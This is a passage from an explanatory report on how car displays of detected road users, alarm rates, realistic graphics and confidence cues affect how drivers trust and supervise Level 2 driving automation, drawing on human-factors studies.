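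One group of 16 drivers had a collision alarm that sounded only for the drive's five real hazards, and another group had no alarm. The other two groups heard the five accurate alarms plus 12 unneeded ones. In one of these groups, the unneeded alarms sounded during harmless events, such as a parked car straightening up or the car ahead slowing to turn right. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms. In the other group, the unneeded alarms, called false alarms, sounded 100 meters before or after such events, apparently at random.

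Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the false ones. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the harmless events led some drivers to brake even without an alarm. Four of the real hazards, such as a parked car pulling out slowly, provide better evidence. Drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked for these more often than any other group. Those who had heard false alarms slowed down less and swerved more often than drivers who had heard only accurate alarms. Average trust in the alarm was 3.8 out of 5 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with accurate alarms only, and 2.5 with false alarms.

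The practical harm is less clear. When another vehicle suddenly pulled out in front of the driver in the last event, the groups' responses did not differ significantly. Collisions were rare and fairly evenly spread across the groups. Lees and Lee acknowledge that their experiment could detect only large effects.

The alarms came about 38 times an hour, which is far more often than in the road test that Lees and Lee cite, where drivers got about one warning per 100 miles, but close to the 30 visible errors an hour in the invented example. However, 29% of the alarms in the simulator signaled a real hazard, compared with 0.1% of the errors in the example.

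The result suggests that drivers will heed a raw display for longer if they can see why its errors happen. When a pedestrian's marker flickers as she walks behind a hedge, the driver can see the reason and may learn that hedges cause such errors. In Lees and Lee's classification, this would be a nuisance alarm, which the designers did not intend but the driver can understand. They suggest, but did not test, that such alarms may help drivers understand a system while also damaging its credibility.

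The errors that drivers can't explain may be the more important ones. If the marker for a pedestrian in plain view on an open street keeps flickering, the driver sees no cause and may blame a faulty screen. But trouble with such an easy case reflects worse on the software than trouble with a hard one.

### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the failure to respond promptly to true alarms after too many false ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it among air traffic controllers whose computers alert them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. They examined 495 alerts from actual air traffic control work, 45% of which were false.

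Air traffic controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true, or that controllers at those centers responded later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. A conference paper by the same group, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close to each other.

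This discounting looks justified. The controllers could follow the aircraft on radar and often knew about a conflict already, so they could judge whether an alert was real. A driver who is watching the road can check a flickering marker in the same way. However, controllers are trained and actively direct traffic, while a Level 2 driver mostly watches. A controller also has good reason to check every alert when more than half are true, whereas a driver has much less reason to check each error if 999 in 1,000 are harmless.

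The study also found that when a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers relied on the alert system more and complied with it less. They were more inclined to leave the aircraft alone when the system gave no alert, but less inclined to act when it gave one. The equivalent for a driver would be a pedestrian in a dark coat at night. The driver may not see her well enough to judge whether her flickering marker matters.

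People who don't respond to a signal haven't necessarily ignored it. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, and that many alerts were very brief. When a pedestrian's marker disappears for a fifth of a second, the error may be over by the time the driver notices it.

Estimates of how many alerts are useless also depend on how researchers count them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of alerts of this kind were nuisances, based partly on how long the alerts lasted and how often air traffic controllers responded. A count that relies on responses can hide a cry-wolf effect, because a true alert that controllers ignored may be counted as a nuisance.

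### What drivers switch off

Drivers can turn off many warnings they dislike, and their settings are some of the best evidence from ordinary cars. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked over 2,000 vehicles being serviced at dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. Systems that warn drivers when they leave their lane, or steer them back, were on in 87% of the vehicles. Visual speed warnings were on in 71%. Of the vehicles that also had an audible speed warning, only 14% had the sound on.

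The gap between 71% and 14% suggests that drivers tolerate a silent signal much more readily than an audible one. That is encouraging for raw displays, but it is evidence about annoyance rather than fatigue, since even a correct speed warning can irritate someone who means to speed. Factory settings may also explain part of the gap. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies*, which covers vehicles observed in 2016, found that owners had left most optional settings unchanged.

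In that earlier study, lane systems were on in only 51% of 983 vehicles, and less often in those with more miles on them. This could be because drivers tired of the systems over time or because older cars had cruder ones. The rise to 87% by 2023 suggests that drivers do not inevitably tire of such systems, although the two studies covered different makes. Cox and colleagues think the rise may be due to better designs and to more systems that steer the car back instead of only warning the driver. In *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), the president of IIHS, an American road-safety research body, also credited growing awareness that the technology can improve safety.

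Drivers still complain about safety technology. One in five switches it off, according to Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026). Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports that only 35% of drivers are "very satisfied" with their assistance systems and attributes the poor acceptance to false alarms. McNamara's *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (2026) reported in November that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, wants carmakers to stop annoying drivers into switching the technology off.

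None of these figures can show whether drivers heed a picture of the road. Researchers can count the drivers who switch off a chime they are tired of, but a driver who is tired of flickering markers can just stop looking at them, which leaves the screen on and the car's settings unchanged.

### Three days of commuting videos

Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, studied how people's reactions to visible errors change with repeated exposure. Fifty people in the United States, with an average age of 36, watched an eight-minute video of a city ride every morning and evening for three days. The videos showed the same route in Ulm, Germany, reversed in the evening to imitate a commute. The researchers presented the car as highly automated, and the viewers did not have to supervise it and could not intervene.

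Every video had markings from real detection software. The markings were blue for vehicles, red for pedestrians and cyclists, and yellow for signs. An icon above each detected pedestrian showed whether the software predicted they would cross. The researchers left many errors visible, but to reduce flicker they removed boxes that almost entirely overlapped.

Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose from 0.94 on the first day to 1.60 on the third. Mental workload and self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly.

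Half of the participants wrote comments, and many were less favorable. Ten of the 25 commenters complained about wrong or unstable markings, such as a statue marked as a person and several unmarked people at a bus stop. Nine objected to clutter or flicker, and one of them reported headaches. Another still found the icons distracting on the second morning but was getting used to them. Those who chose to comment may have had stronger opinions than the rest, so the comments can't show how common these reactions were.

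Rising trust could be a sign of learning. Participants rated the car as more predictable on the third day than on the first, and they had probably become better at reading the icons. But they don't seem to have learned much about the software's limits. Their agreement with the statement that the car recognizes all pedestrians perfectly in every situation was higher later in the study than at the start, although the software had not improved. If they had mainly learned from the errors what the car could not do, their agreement should have fallen.

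Another possibility is habituation, which means reacting less to something because it has become familiar. The comment about getting used to the icons fits this. Habituation would make the ride more pleasant for a passenger, but it could be the start of alarm fatigue for a supervising driver. The study can't confirm habituation because it didn't measure how much participants looked at the markings or whether they noticed fewer errors over time.

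Participants also showed signs of overtrust. Their average agreement that the car recognizes all vehicles perfectly in every situation was 5.68 out of 7 after the morning rides and 5.84 after the evening ones, although no detection software is that good. But as in the earlier video studies, the detection software was not driving the car, so their trust can't be compared with trust in real automated driving. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the display brought expectations into line with what automated vehicles can realistically do, but they did not measure how accurate those expectations were.

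The six uneventful rides, rather than the markings, might have raised trust, much as stress fell over four overtaking maneuvers in the fog experiment by Woide and colleagues. Every participant saw the markings in every video, so no group watched the same rides without them.

The study can't show whether supervising drivers develop alarm fatigue. The six videos lasted 48 minutes in total. With the rates in the invented example, a driver would see about 24 errors in that time and have only a 2.4% chance of seeing one that mattered. Participants also had nothing to do when an error appeared, so no response could become slower or less frequent. To detect fatigue, researchers would have to follow supervising drivers for weeks or months, then safely stage a consequential error on the display and measure whether these drivers reacted more slowly than people new to the display.

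## Whether realistic graphics make a car seem more competent

A driver who no longer checks the screen for errors still notices how good it looks. The graphics in some cars are now very good, with light reflecting off surfaces and brake lights glowing on the vehicles ahead. Drivers may mistake this for a sign that the car perceives the road well, although the graphics could look just as good if it did not.

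### What "polished" can mean

A display can be "polished" in four ways, in almost any combination. Its surfaces and lighting can be lifelike, with shadows and reflections. Its motion can be steady, so that objects move smoothly instead of jumping or flickering. It can be complete, showing every road user the driver needs to know about. And it can show each object as the right type, so that a cyclist appears as a cyclist.

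Suppose a car is following a bus down a wet street, past three parked cars and a cyclist. Its screen could show them in any of these ways:

| What the screen shows | Lifelike | Steady | Complete | Right types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray boxes with the labels "bus", "car" and "cyclist", which jump about slightly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A street with reflections in the puddles, a bus and three cars, but no cyclist | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
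| The same street with the cyclist drawn as a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The gray boxes look worst, but only they show every road user correctly.

These properties come from different parts of the software. Designers and rendering software produce the surfaces and lighting, which would look the same with a much worse detector. Steady motion comes largely from the filters described earlier. Whether the screen shows every object, and shows it as the right type, depends mainly on the perception software, although the screen can also omit or mislabel an object that the software got right. Surfaces and lighting are the easiest properties for a driver to judge, but they reveal the least about the car's perception. To find out whether a cyclist is missing from the screen, the driver has to look at the road.

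A lifelike picture also needs details that the sensors may not have supplied. If the software has not determined which way a delivery van is facing, the screen still has to show it facing one way or the other, and the driver can't tell that the direction is a guess.

### Game engines on the dashboard

A game engine is software that draws moving three-dimensional scenes quickly enough for someone to interact with them. One of the best known is Unreal Engine, from the American company Epic Games. Epic Games counts over 35 car models that have shipped with displays using it, and more than two million such cars on the road (*Five years, 35 car models*, 2025). The first was an electric GMC Hummer in 2020, followed by cars from makes including Rivian, Ford, Lincoln and Volvo.

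These figures don't show how many cars draw a realistic picture of the road, because most of the uses Epic Games describes are for something else. Ford's Mustang has customizable gauges, and a Geely sedan has a 3D model of itself that the owner can use to control the windows and trunk. Ford's latest displays also include driver-assistance graphics. A game engine doesn't have to produce realistic images, either. Rivian chose a playful illustrated style for its driving-mode screens, where clouds, grass and flowers move around a drawing of the truck. Presumably no owner thinks the truck has detected these decorative flowers. A tree in a picture of the road is more ambiguous, since it could be a detected object or part of the scenery.

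Tesla's *Disclaimers*, a chapter of the Model 3 manual, says that the car "uses the Unreal Engine" but doesn't specify on which screens or for what. The Model Y manual has the same notice. BASENOR's *Tesla Owner Manuals Officially Confirm Unreal Engine Visualizations* treats this notice as proof that the engine draws the car's surroundings.

Less authoritative sources also suggest that it does. According to *Tesla Autopilot UI Could Get Major Unreal Engine Upgrade*, on the fan site Tesla North, a well-known investigator of Tesla's software found the engine in a 2025 update for some Model S and Model X cars, where it was already drawing the owner's car on the main screen. BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories, reports that an April 2026 update brought better reflections, smoother rendering and more realistic lighting, and that a later one made brake lights more prominent.

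A brake light on the screen can be useful if it comes on only when the software detects that the vehicle ahead is braking, while a reflection on that vehicle's hood is decoration. Both make the picture more lifelike, so a driver's general impression of realism would not distinguish the useful detail from the decorative one.

Tesla North suggests that more realistic graphics could boost drivers' confidence in Tesla's semi-autonomous systems, and presents this as a benefit. More confidence would help drivers who trust the car too little. For other drivers, confidence gained only from the graphics is the problem that concerns critics of polished displays.

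### From a good picture to less supervision

The critics argue that drivers judge how well the car perceives the road by how good the picture looks. This judgment is unreliable because a car with poor perception can still display good graphics. Drivers could correct it by comparing the screen with the road, but the critics say they rarely do, so they trust the car too much and supervise it less.

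The quality of a car's graphics is nearly independent of the quality of its perception. A software update can improve the reflections on the screen without changing the cameras. Across all the cars on sale, though, the two may be somewhat connected, because a maker that can afford good graphics can probably also afford good engineers. Suppose half of all models have good perception, and lifelike graphics appear in 60% of those and 40% of the rest. Then 60% of the models with lifelike graphics have good perception. A buyer who knew only that a car had lifelike graphics would be right to raise their estimate of the chance that its perception is good from 50% to 60%, but not to 90%.

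Even if realistic graphics were strongly linked to driving competence, once someone has bought the car they would not help that person decide when to watch more closely, which is what a supervising driver most needs to know. The rendered reflections look the same at a junction the car handles well and at one where it is about to overlook a cyclist.

Reasonable evidence suggests that drivers rarely check the picture. They only glance at a center screen, and most of the students who searched for brick models followed the arrow even when it was wrong. The evidence that drivers check a lifelike picture less often than a plain one is weaker, since both are hard to check for the same reasons.

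Drivers who trust the car more also don't necessarily supervise it less. A car that follows the United Nations rules for Level 2 systems warns drivers who look away from the road for too long, however much they trust it. But these warnings can't stop a driver from looking at the road while thinking about something else, or from waiting an extra second for the car to brake. An experiment would therefore have to measure how drivers respond to hazards as well as where they look.

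The whole argument depends on the claim that people judge how well a car perceives the road by how good its picture looks. This seems plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from settings quite unlike a car's picture of the road.

### Naive realism

The best-known criticism of realistic displays comes from research for the US Navy. In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) reviewed their own experiments on displays that show the positions of ships, aircraft and other objects. Users repeatedly preferred realistic displays and expected to perform better with them, but performed worse. They attribute this to naive realism, which they define as "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays". Seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, so people assume a display that resembles the world will be easy to read.

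In one set of experiments, people had to name, memorize and search for vessels and aircraft shown either as realistic miniature 3D icons or as abstract military symbols. Users preferred the icons, but identified objects better with the symbols. Many real aircraft look alike, so realistic icons of them do too, whereas designers had made the symbols easy to tell apart. A realistic drawing can also be ambiguous. In one example from Smallman and St. John, two aircraft icons seem to be flying in the same direction, but one is flying level toward the southeast and the other is descending toward the east.

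A lifelike street could have the same problem. Cyclists and motorcyclists look similar from behind, especially when they are a few millimeters tall on a screen. A symbol with oversized bicycle wheels would be less realistic but easier to recognize. Smallman and St. John recommend this kind of caricature and report that people liked such icons and performed well with them. A carmaker may therefore be able to make a display that drivers like and can read.

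Realistic 3D views also make distances hard to judge. Perspective shrinks depths much faster than widths as things get farther away, but people tend to assume that both shrink at the same rate. For example, a lane looks half as wide at 100 meters as it does at 50, but a 10-meter stretch of it takes up only about a quarter of the height on the screen that it would at 50. A viewer who expects the height to halve too would think the stretch was about 5 meters long. According to Smallman and St. John, 71% of the drawings by a large sample of psychology students showed this mistake. A driver may therefore not notice that the screen has placed a distant pedestrian 10 meters too far away. A windshield overlay reduces this difficulty because a correctly placed marker lines up with the pedestrian.

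The findings about detecting changes are the most relevant to missing markers. In a busy situation, users who were actively watching the display could be little better than chance at detecting changes, and they overestimated how well they could do it. A tool that listed the important changes in a table cut misses to zero and improved response times by as much as 80%. An instant replay was worse than having no tool, because users missed new changes while they were watching the old ones, although many participants and fellow researchers had expected it to help.

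A driver who only glances at the screen will probably do no better. But this is true of any busy display, plain or lifelike, so it is not an argument against realism in particular.

Naive realism is also a different mistake from overtrust. A Navy officer who thinks a 3D display is easy to read trusts their own eyes too much, but may know that the radar misses things. In a car, a driver making this mistake thinks "I would notice if it missed someone," while a driver with overtrust thinks "It doesn't miss anyone." Both may watch the road less than they should, but showing the car's failures to the first driver won't help, because they already know that the car fails.

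People can prefer a realistic display for reasons other than naive realism. Smallman and St. John suggest that some users want one because they fear designers will otherwise leave out something important. Tesla owners would have had reason for that fear when their cars reacted to speed bumps that the screen did not show.

### Realism and reliance in a search for targets

Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, came closer to testing whether realism changes how much people rely on a machine. They had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and look for camouflaged targets in terrain shown at one of two levels of realism. The display cued the location of some targets, and the cues were either always right or right 75% of the time.

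Yeh and Wickens report that people relied more on reliable cues when the terrain was more realistic, but they don't report this for less reliable cues. The increase is not overtrust, since people should rely heavily on a cue that is always right. Overtrust would have meant following the less reliable cues too readily.

The cues helped people find the targets they were expecting but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable.

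*Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000), a dissertation with closely related findings, reports that realism had no direct effect on trust in the display. Realism mattered because targets were harder to see in a more realistic scene. People can reasonably rely more on a cue when the target is hard to see, without believing that better graphics come from a better machine.

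This suggests a different risk for cars. A small drawing of a cyclist may be hard to find on a screen full of trees, shadows and reflections. The driver might then look only at highlighted objects and miss a cyclist who isn't highlighted. A designer could reduce that risk by making road users stand out from the background, even in a lifelike scene.

The experiment can't settle the question for drivers. It had few participants, and it varied the realism of the terrain they were searching, whereas a driver searches the real road, which looks the same whatever is on the screen.

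*Context-Based Interface Prototyping* (2024) compared real-world and computer-generated scenes of an automated vehicle, and its 42 participants' trust in the vehicle did not differ significantly between the two. Six participants nevertheless attributed their higher trust in the real-world version to the vehicle's more realistic driving. One said that the computer-generated vehicle felt "fast and manic", which another connected to the way it glided sideways. These people were reacting to the vehicle's movement, not to its paint or the lighting. Six others trusted the vehicle more because the real-world scenes showed that it could operate safely. This was reasonable, because footage of a real vehicle, unlike a lifelike drawing on a dashboard, is some evidence that the vehicle works.

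### Whether a bad display makes the car look bad

If people judge a car's abilities by its display, a display they dislike should lower their opinion of the car. The online study by Colley, Rädler and colleagues found something like this. Its 216 participants, all in the United States, imagined being in a highly automated car that they did not have to supervise. Each of eight groups watched the same ride through the center of Ulm with a different combination of markings.

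For half of the participants, the video included predictions. A colored circle above each pedestrian showed whether they were likely to cross, and arrows showed where other vehicles would go. These participants found the display more cluttered and complex than those who saw no predictions. They also gave the car lower ratings:

| Average rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
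| Visual clutter (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Display complexity (1 to 5) | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Recognizes all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Recognizes all vehicles (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Steering (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |

Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, where an impression of one quality influences people's judgment of others. The lower rating for pedestrian recognition is not good evidence of it, because some of the predictions about pedestrians were wrong, which gave viewers reason to doubt how well the software recognized what pedestrians were doing.

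The steering rating is better evidence, because every video showed the same ride with identical steering. But the difference was only 0.35 points (p = 0.03), and it was one of dozens of comparisons, some of which would probably give a p-value that low by chance. Ratings of the car's driving style and speed control did not differ significantly. A viewer might also have reasoned that a car with poor predictions would steer badly in harder situations.

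Any halo effect ran in the opposite direction from the one critics fear. A cluttered display seems to have made the car look worse, but that doesn't imply an attractive one would make it look better than it is. Hardly any displays scored significantly better than the plain video on any measure. Showing the car's planned path even lowered average trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5, whereas it raised trust among drivers in the silent-failure simulator. More elaborate graphics therefore don't reliably raise trust, though the study did not vary how lifelike the graphics were.

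Other parts of the car can affect people's trust in its driving. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Environment Becomes the Interface*, varied the lighting and scent of a simulated self-driving cabin with 24 participants. Those who rated the cabin's atmosphere more highly also tended to trust the automated system more, although lighting and scent don't show how well a car drives. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may use such cues when they can't judge the system's competence directly. But the same people gave both ratings, so someone in a good mood might have rated both the cabin and the system highly. The participants were also passengers, and a supervising driver has more opportunity to watch how the car drives.

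The closest evidence from supervising drivers comes from Frison's doctoral thesis, *The DAUX Framework* (2020). Frison concluded from a Level 2 simulator study that every property of an automated car, including the looks and usability of a built-in interface, affects how secure drivers feel. Frison considers this influence mistaken and recommends that the car always show how well the automation is currently performing. The finding makes the critics' argument more plausible for drivers. However, the interface in the study was a general in-vehicle information system, and drivers can feel secure without thinking that the car detects every pedestrian, perhaps because an interface that is pleasant to use puts them in a calmer mood.

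A display's content may matter more than its realism. Häuslschmid and colleagues (2017), in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, compared several displays for an automated car, including a simulated chauffeur and a miniature version of the car's surroundings. According to Colley and colleagues, the miniature world raised trust the most. It shows more of the car's interpretation of the road than the chauffeur, which gives the car a human appearance. Because the displays differed in both appearance and content, the comparison can't separate their effects on trust.

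### Whether a clearer picture exposes omissions

Better graphics might also help drivers spot the car's errors. On a cluttered or jumpy screen, a driver may struggle to tell what is shown, let alone what is missing. If the picture is clear and normally matches the road, a mismatch should be easier to notice.

A display helps drivers notice missed detections mainly by being complete. Suppose the software detects 980 of 1,000 cyclists. If the screen draws every detected cyclist, any cyclist missing from it is one the software missed. If the screen leaves out 30% of the detected cyclists, it omits those 294 as well as the 20 the software missed, so only about 1 missing cyclist in 16 is a missed detection. The driver soon learns that the software has usually detected a cyclist who is missing from the screen. A normally complete display is therefore much better for finding missed detections, whether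 it draws cyclists as people on bicycles or as plain triangles.

Lifelike surfaces probably help drivers notice objects the car displays by mistake more than objects it misses. When the Tesla behind the truck showed an endless trail of traffic lights, anyone could see that something was wrong, because highways don't look like that. Such an object should stand out more when the rest of the picture closely resembles a real street. But when the car misses a cyclist, a lifelike picture still looks like a normal street.

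*Naturalism* (Pijnenburg, 2017), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether people notice a vanishing marker sooner when the markers follow the road more closely. In the study, 28 students watched driving videos overlaid with two blue stripes and a dot. The stripes indicated that the car could detect the edges of its lane, and the dot indicated that it could detect objects ahead. Participants had to respond as soon as the stripes or the dot disappeared.

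The display had three versions. In the "arbitrary" one, the markers stayed still. In the "semi-natural" one, the stripes bent with the road and the dot moved up or down with the distance to the vehicle ahead. In the "natural" one, the stripes lay along the actual lane edges and the dot became a flat disk on the road. All three used plain blue shapes, so they differed in how the markers moved and where they were, but not in how lifelike their surfaces looked.

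All 28 students watched short clips, but each display appeared with different clips, some much harder than others. The results for Level 2 supervision are more informative, because Pijnenburg balanced the displays across three five-minute videos. The 18 students in this part responded in an average of 1.08 seconds with the fixed markers, 0.79 with the semi-natural ones and 0.85 with the natural ones. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 meters in the 0.3 seconds between the slowest and fastest averages. The overall difference in response time was statistically significant, but no two displays differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants found the task less mentally demanding with the natural display than with the semi-natural one (39 against 49 out of 100).

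Pijnenburg thinks the moving markers helped because they gave drivers a hint of when a failure was likely. For instance, the stripes bent before a sharp turn, which was one of the situations where the markers tended to disappear. A carmaker could get the same benefit from even a very plain display if its markers followed the road.

The students also had an easier task than a driver. They knew that markers would disappear and had nothing else to do, and they noticed 106 of the 108 disappearances. The videos did not respond to their actions, and without eye tracking, Pijnenburg couldn't tell whether they watched the road or only the blue shapes. The thesis didn't measure trust, so the natural display might have made the automation seem more capable while also making its failures easier to notice.

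### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have changed only how lifelike a car's picture of the road looks and measured how much drivers trusted the car or how closely they supervised it. The existing studies also changed something else, used a different kind of display, or tested people who had nothing to supervise.

A direct test would need at least four groups of Level 2 drivers. Two groups would see plain shapes, and the other two would see lifelike road users with the same positions and movements, so that smoother motion couldn't explain a difference between the displays. Within each pair, one group would have a car that detects nearly everyone and the other a car that misses more people, with the misses visible on the screen. The drivers would estimate how many pedestrians out of a hundred their car detects, and the experimenters would measure where the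 drivers looked and how soon they braked for a pedestrian the car had missed.

If the critics are right, drivers shown lifelike graphics would overestimate the worse car more than drivers shown plain shapes, and would brake later. If a clearer picture instead makes omissions easier to notice, they would judge the car more accurately and brake sooner. The same driver could also show both effects, overestimating the car but still quickly noticing when a pedestrian was missing from the display.

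Such an experiment would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two groups, compared with the 12 per display in the silent-failure simulator. It would also have to last longer than one session, because a driver may be impressed by reflections on the dashboard at first but hardly notice them after seeing them every day for a month.

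## Displays that show doubt or only selected errors

A carmaker can tell drivers that a detection is uncertain, which is the useful part of a detector's flicker, without making them watch a marker blink on and off. The screen could draw the woman at the curb as a steady figure and color her red to show low confidence in the detection.

### Four designs between raw and smoothed

A display can show a confidence level for each detected object, for example through the color of its marker. It can show one confidence level for the whole car, for example as a row of bars. It can show doubtful detections only near the car's planned path and draw everything else steadily. Or it can look steady everywhere until confidence falls below a limit, and then change visibly.

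| Design | What the driver learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on each object | Which road user the software is unsure about | Why it is unsure |
| One overall level | When to watch the road more closely | Where to look |
| Doubt only near the path | Which doubtful object could matter in the next few seconds | Weaknesses that appear elsewhere in the scene |
| Steady until a limit | That confidence is unusually low | Every change above the limit |

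These designs can only show signs of doubt, such as a low confidence score or a label that keeps changing. They can't pick out the actual errors, because software that could tell which detections were wrong could correct them.

Marking each object gives the driver the most detail, but the same score can represent different kinds of uncertainty. The software may detect a person at the curb with high confidence but be unable to classify them as a pedestrian or a cyclist, or it may be unable to tell a pedestrian from a shadow. Both cases could produce a score of 0.5 and the same red figure, although the car is much more likely to ignore a shadow than a cyclist. A display can distinguish these cases by drawing a generic shape when only the category is uncertain, much as Tesla does with its marker for unidentified objects.

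An overall level has to combine many scores into one, and the obvious methods work badly. Suppose a street has 20 road users, and the software gives 19 of them a score of 0.95 and the woman at the curb 0.45. The average is 0.925, compared with 0.95 if she had scored like everyone else, so the bars would hardly move. If the software then stops detecting her, her score drops out of the average, which goes back up to 0.95, and the display would show more confidence than before.

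Showing the lowest confidence score instead of the average would draw attention to a person the car is unsure about, but on a busy street the car is often unsure about at least one object. If each of 20 objects independently has a 5% chance of a low score at any moment, at least one has a low score 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so drivers would soon get used to seeing a low score.

Showing doubt only near the planned path removes much of this clutter. In the invented example of 30 visible errors an hour, it would raise the share of displayed errors that matter from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110, while hiding a tenth of the ones that matter. But the software has to predict what will come near the path, such as a pedestrian about to step off the sidewalk. In the Tempe crash, the system never correctly predicted the woman's path, so a display that relied on the same predictions might not have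 shown doubt about her. Including everything within a few meters of the path, whichever way each object seems to be heading, would be safer, but it would bring back some of the clutter on a crowded street.

This kind of display also hides some errors that drivers could learn from, such as flickering markers for people in dark coats on the far sidewalk.

A display that stays steady until confidence falls below a limit is the easiest to live with. With a single limit of 0.5, however, the warning would flicker for the woman at the curb, whose score hovered around that value. Engineers usually solve this with two limits. The warning could come on below 0.5 and go off only above 0.7, so it would appear when her score first dipped and then stay on. If the lower limit were 0.4, the warning would never appear, and the driver would see the same steady picture as for a pedestrian who scores 0.99. A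 driver who has learned that the display warns of trouble may then assume that nothing is wrong.

### Errors that come without doubt

All four designs fail when the detector gives a wrong result with high confidence. Suppose the software mistakes a motorcycle's two close-set rear lights for those of a car much farther away, and gives this "car" a confidence score of 0.97. Its marker has the color for high confidence, the overall confidence level stays high, and no limit is crossed. A display that shows doubt only near the planned path shows none. The driver sees a steady, high-confidence marker for a distant car, although the vehicle is a motorcycle just ahead.

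Carmakers can reduce this problem by checking how often detections with a given score turn out to be real. If only 65% of the detections that score 0.8 are real, the display can treat that score as 65%. But this corrects the scores only on average, so the score for a particular motorcycle may still be wrong. The correction also works only in conditions like those the maker tested, so one based on dry roads may be badly off in snow.

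Missed objects are an even harder problem, because a pedestrian the software has not detected has no marker to color. Coloring the other markers could make her absence from the display harder to notice, because a driver who has learned to look for red figures will look at those.

An overall level of doubt has an advantage if the software calculates it from driving conditions instead of from the scores of detected objects. Fog, low sun or dirt on a camera can make missed detections more likely, and the software may be able to measure these conditions even when it can't detect a pedestrian. The display could then warn the driver that the car is more likely to miss people, though not that it has just missed one. This works only if the car recognizes the bad conditions, which Tesla's warning system often failed to do in time in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

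### Overall confidence in snow and fog

The best evidence about drivers comes from displays that show the car's overall uncertainty. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group had seven bars in the instrument cluster that showed how well the car could drive itself in those conditions, and the other group had no bars. Drivers with the bars took control faster when they needed to and trusted the automation less.

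Drivers who saw the bars also spent more time looking away from the road. This is a benefit if drivers are allowed to do other things until they have to take over, since the bars let them relax when the car was driving well and still respond quickly when it wasn't. At Level 2, where the driver must supervise, it would be a serious drawback. A driver who looks away whenever the bars are high is relying on the display to reveal every problem, and it can't reveal errors the car makes with high confidence.

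The lower trust was probably appropriate, because snow makes automated driving harder. But a lower average doesn't show that drivers trusted the car less when it was having difficulty and more when it wasn't. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath found that a similar cue raised trust. They displayed a schematic face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations, and drivers who saw it kept a greater safety margin when they took over. Both displays seem to have helped drivers take over. Their effects on trust may have differed because the face appeared only when there was a problem, so its absence was reassuring, while the bars constantly reminded drivers that the car had limits.

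In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues examined whether trust changes with the conditions from moment to moment. In a simulator, 34 people rode along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while searching for targets on a tablet. The car was at Level 3, where the driver may do other things but has to take over when prompted. Visibility varied with the fog, from about 90 meters to 1 kilometer. For one group, the instrument cluster showed an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up.

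Everyone could see the fog by looking up, but only people shown the heartbeat trusted the car less when visibility was poor. In thick fog, they also looked at the road more and solved fewer puzzles on the tablet. Neither trust nor attention changed significantly in the group without the heartbeat. The heartbeat apparently made people treat the fog as a problem for the car, which those without it did not do.

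The trust ratings are less convincing than the behavior. Participants watched a number rise and fall and then told the experimenter their trust as a percentage, so some may have translated one number into the other. That doesn't explain as easily why they moved their eyes from the tablet to the road.

At the end, a stopped vehicle appeared ahead in thick fog while another car was overtaking. Seven seconds before it would have hit the vehicle, the car asked the driver to take over. People shown the heartbeat didn't respond significantly faster (2.1 seconds compared with 2.4), but they took over more safely. At their closest, they were 2.8 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds in the other group, and they swerved less sharply. Because the heartbeat had been at its maximum for the 40 seconds before the request, many of them were probably already watching the road and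 had a better idea of what was around them.

This is good evidence that a correct cue helps, but the heartbeat was unusually accurate. It followed the simulator's exact visibility, which a real car would have to estimate, and it was at its highest when the car's only failure occurred. Showing one overall level also suits weather better than most other causes of error, because fog affects the detection of nearly everything at once. A heartbeat would be much less useful if the car had trouble detecting a single pedestrian on a clear day.

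The display clearly and significantly increased the effort participants reported. Kunze and colleagues conclude that it significantly increased workload, but none of their other workload questions showed a significant difference. Participants disliked having to keep checking the heartbeat, and they spent about 12% of the time before the takeover request looking at it. Even in clear air, they solved fewer puzzles than the other group. The puzzles wouldn't matter for a Level 2 driver, but glances at the instrument cluster take time away from watching the road.

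### Cues that drivers don't have to look at

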